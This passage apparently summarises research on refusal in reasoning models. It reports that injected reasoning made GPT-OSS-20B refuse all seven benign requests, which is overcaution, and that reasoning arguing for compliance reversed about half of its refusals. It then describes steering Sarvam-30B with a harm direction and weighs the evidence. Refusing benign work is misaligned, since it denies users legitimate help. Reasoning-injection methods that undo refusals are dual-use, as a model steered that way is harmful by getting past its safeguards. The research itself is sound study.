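In GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, the content of the reasoning affects whether the model refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that argued for refusal, the model refused all seven benign requests. Reasoning that argued for complying reversed six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a repeat. The samples are small, but the results show that the decision was not always fixed by the time the model finished reading the prompt.

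In Sarvam-30B, adding the harm direction once at layer 10 raised the log-probability of a refusal token by 1.7 at that layer, but the increase had disappeared by the output. Adding the direction at every generated token often restored refusal. The paper concludes that refusal in this model develops over the course of generation. The test of adding the direction once is weak evidence for that, because the refusal token's log-probability at the output was about −38 without steering (a probability of roughly 2 in 10¹⁷). A refusal was therefore practically impossible at that token, even if the addition made one more likely later. The researchers did not repeat the test in a second reasoning model.
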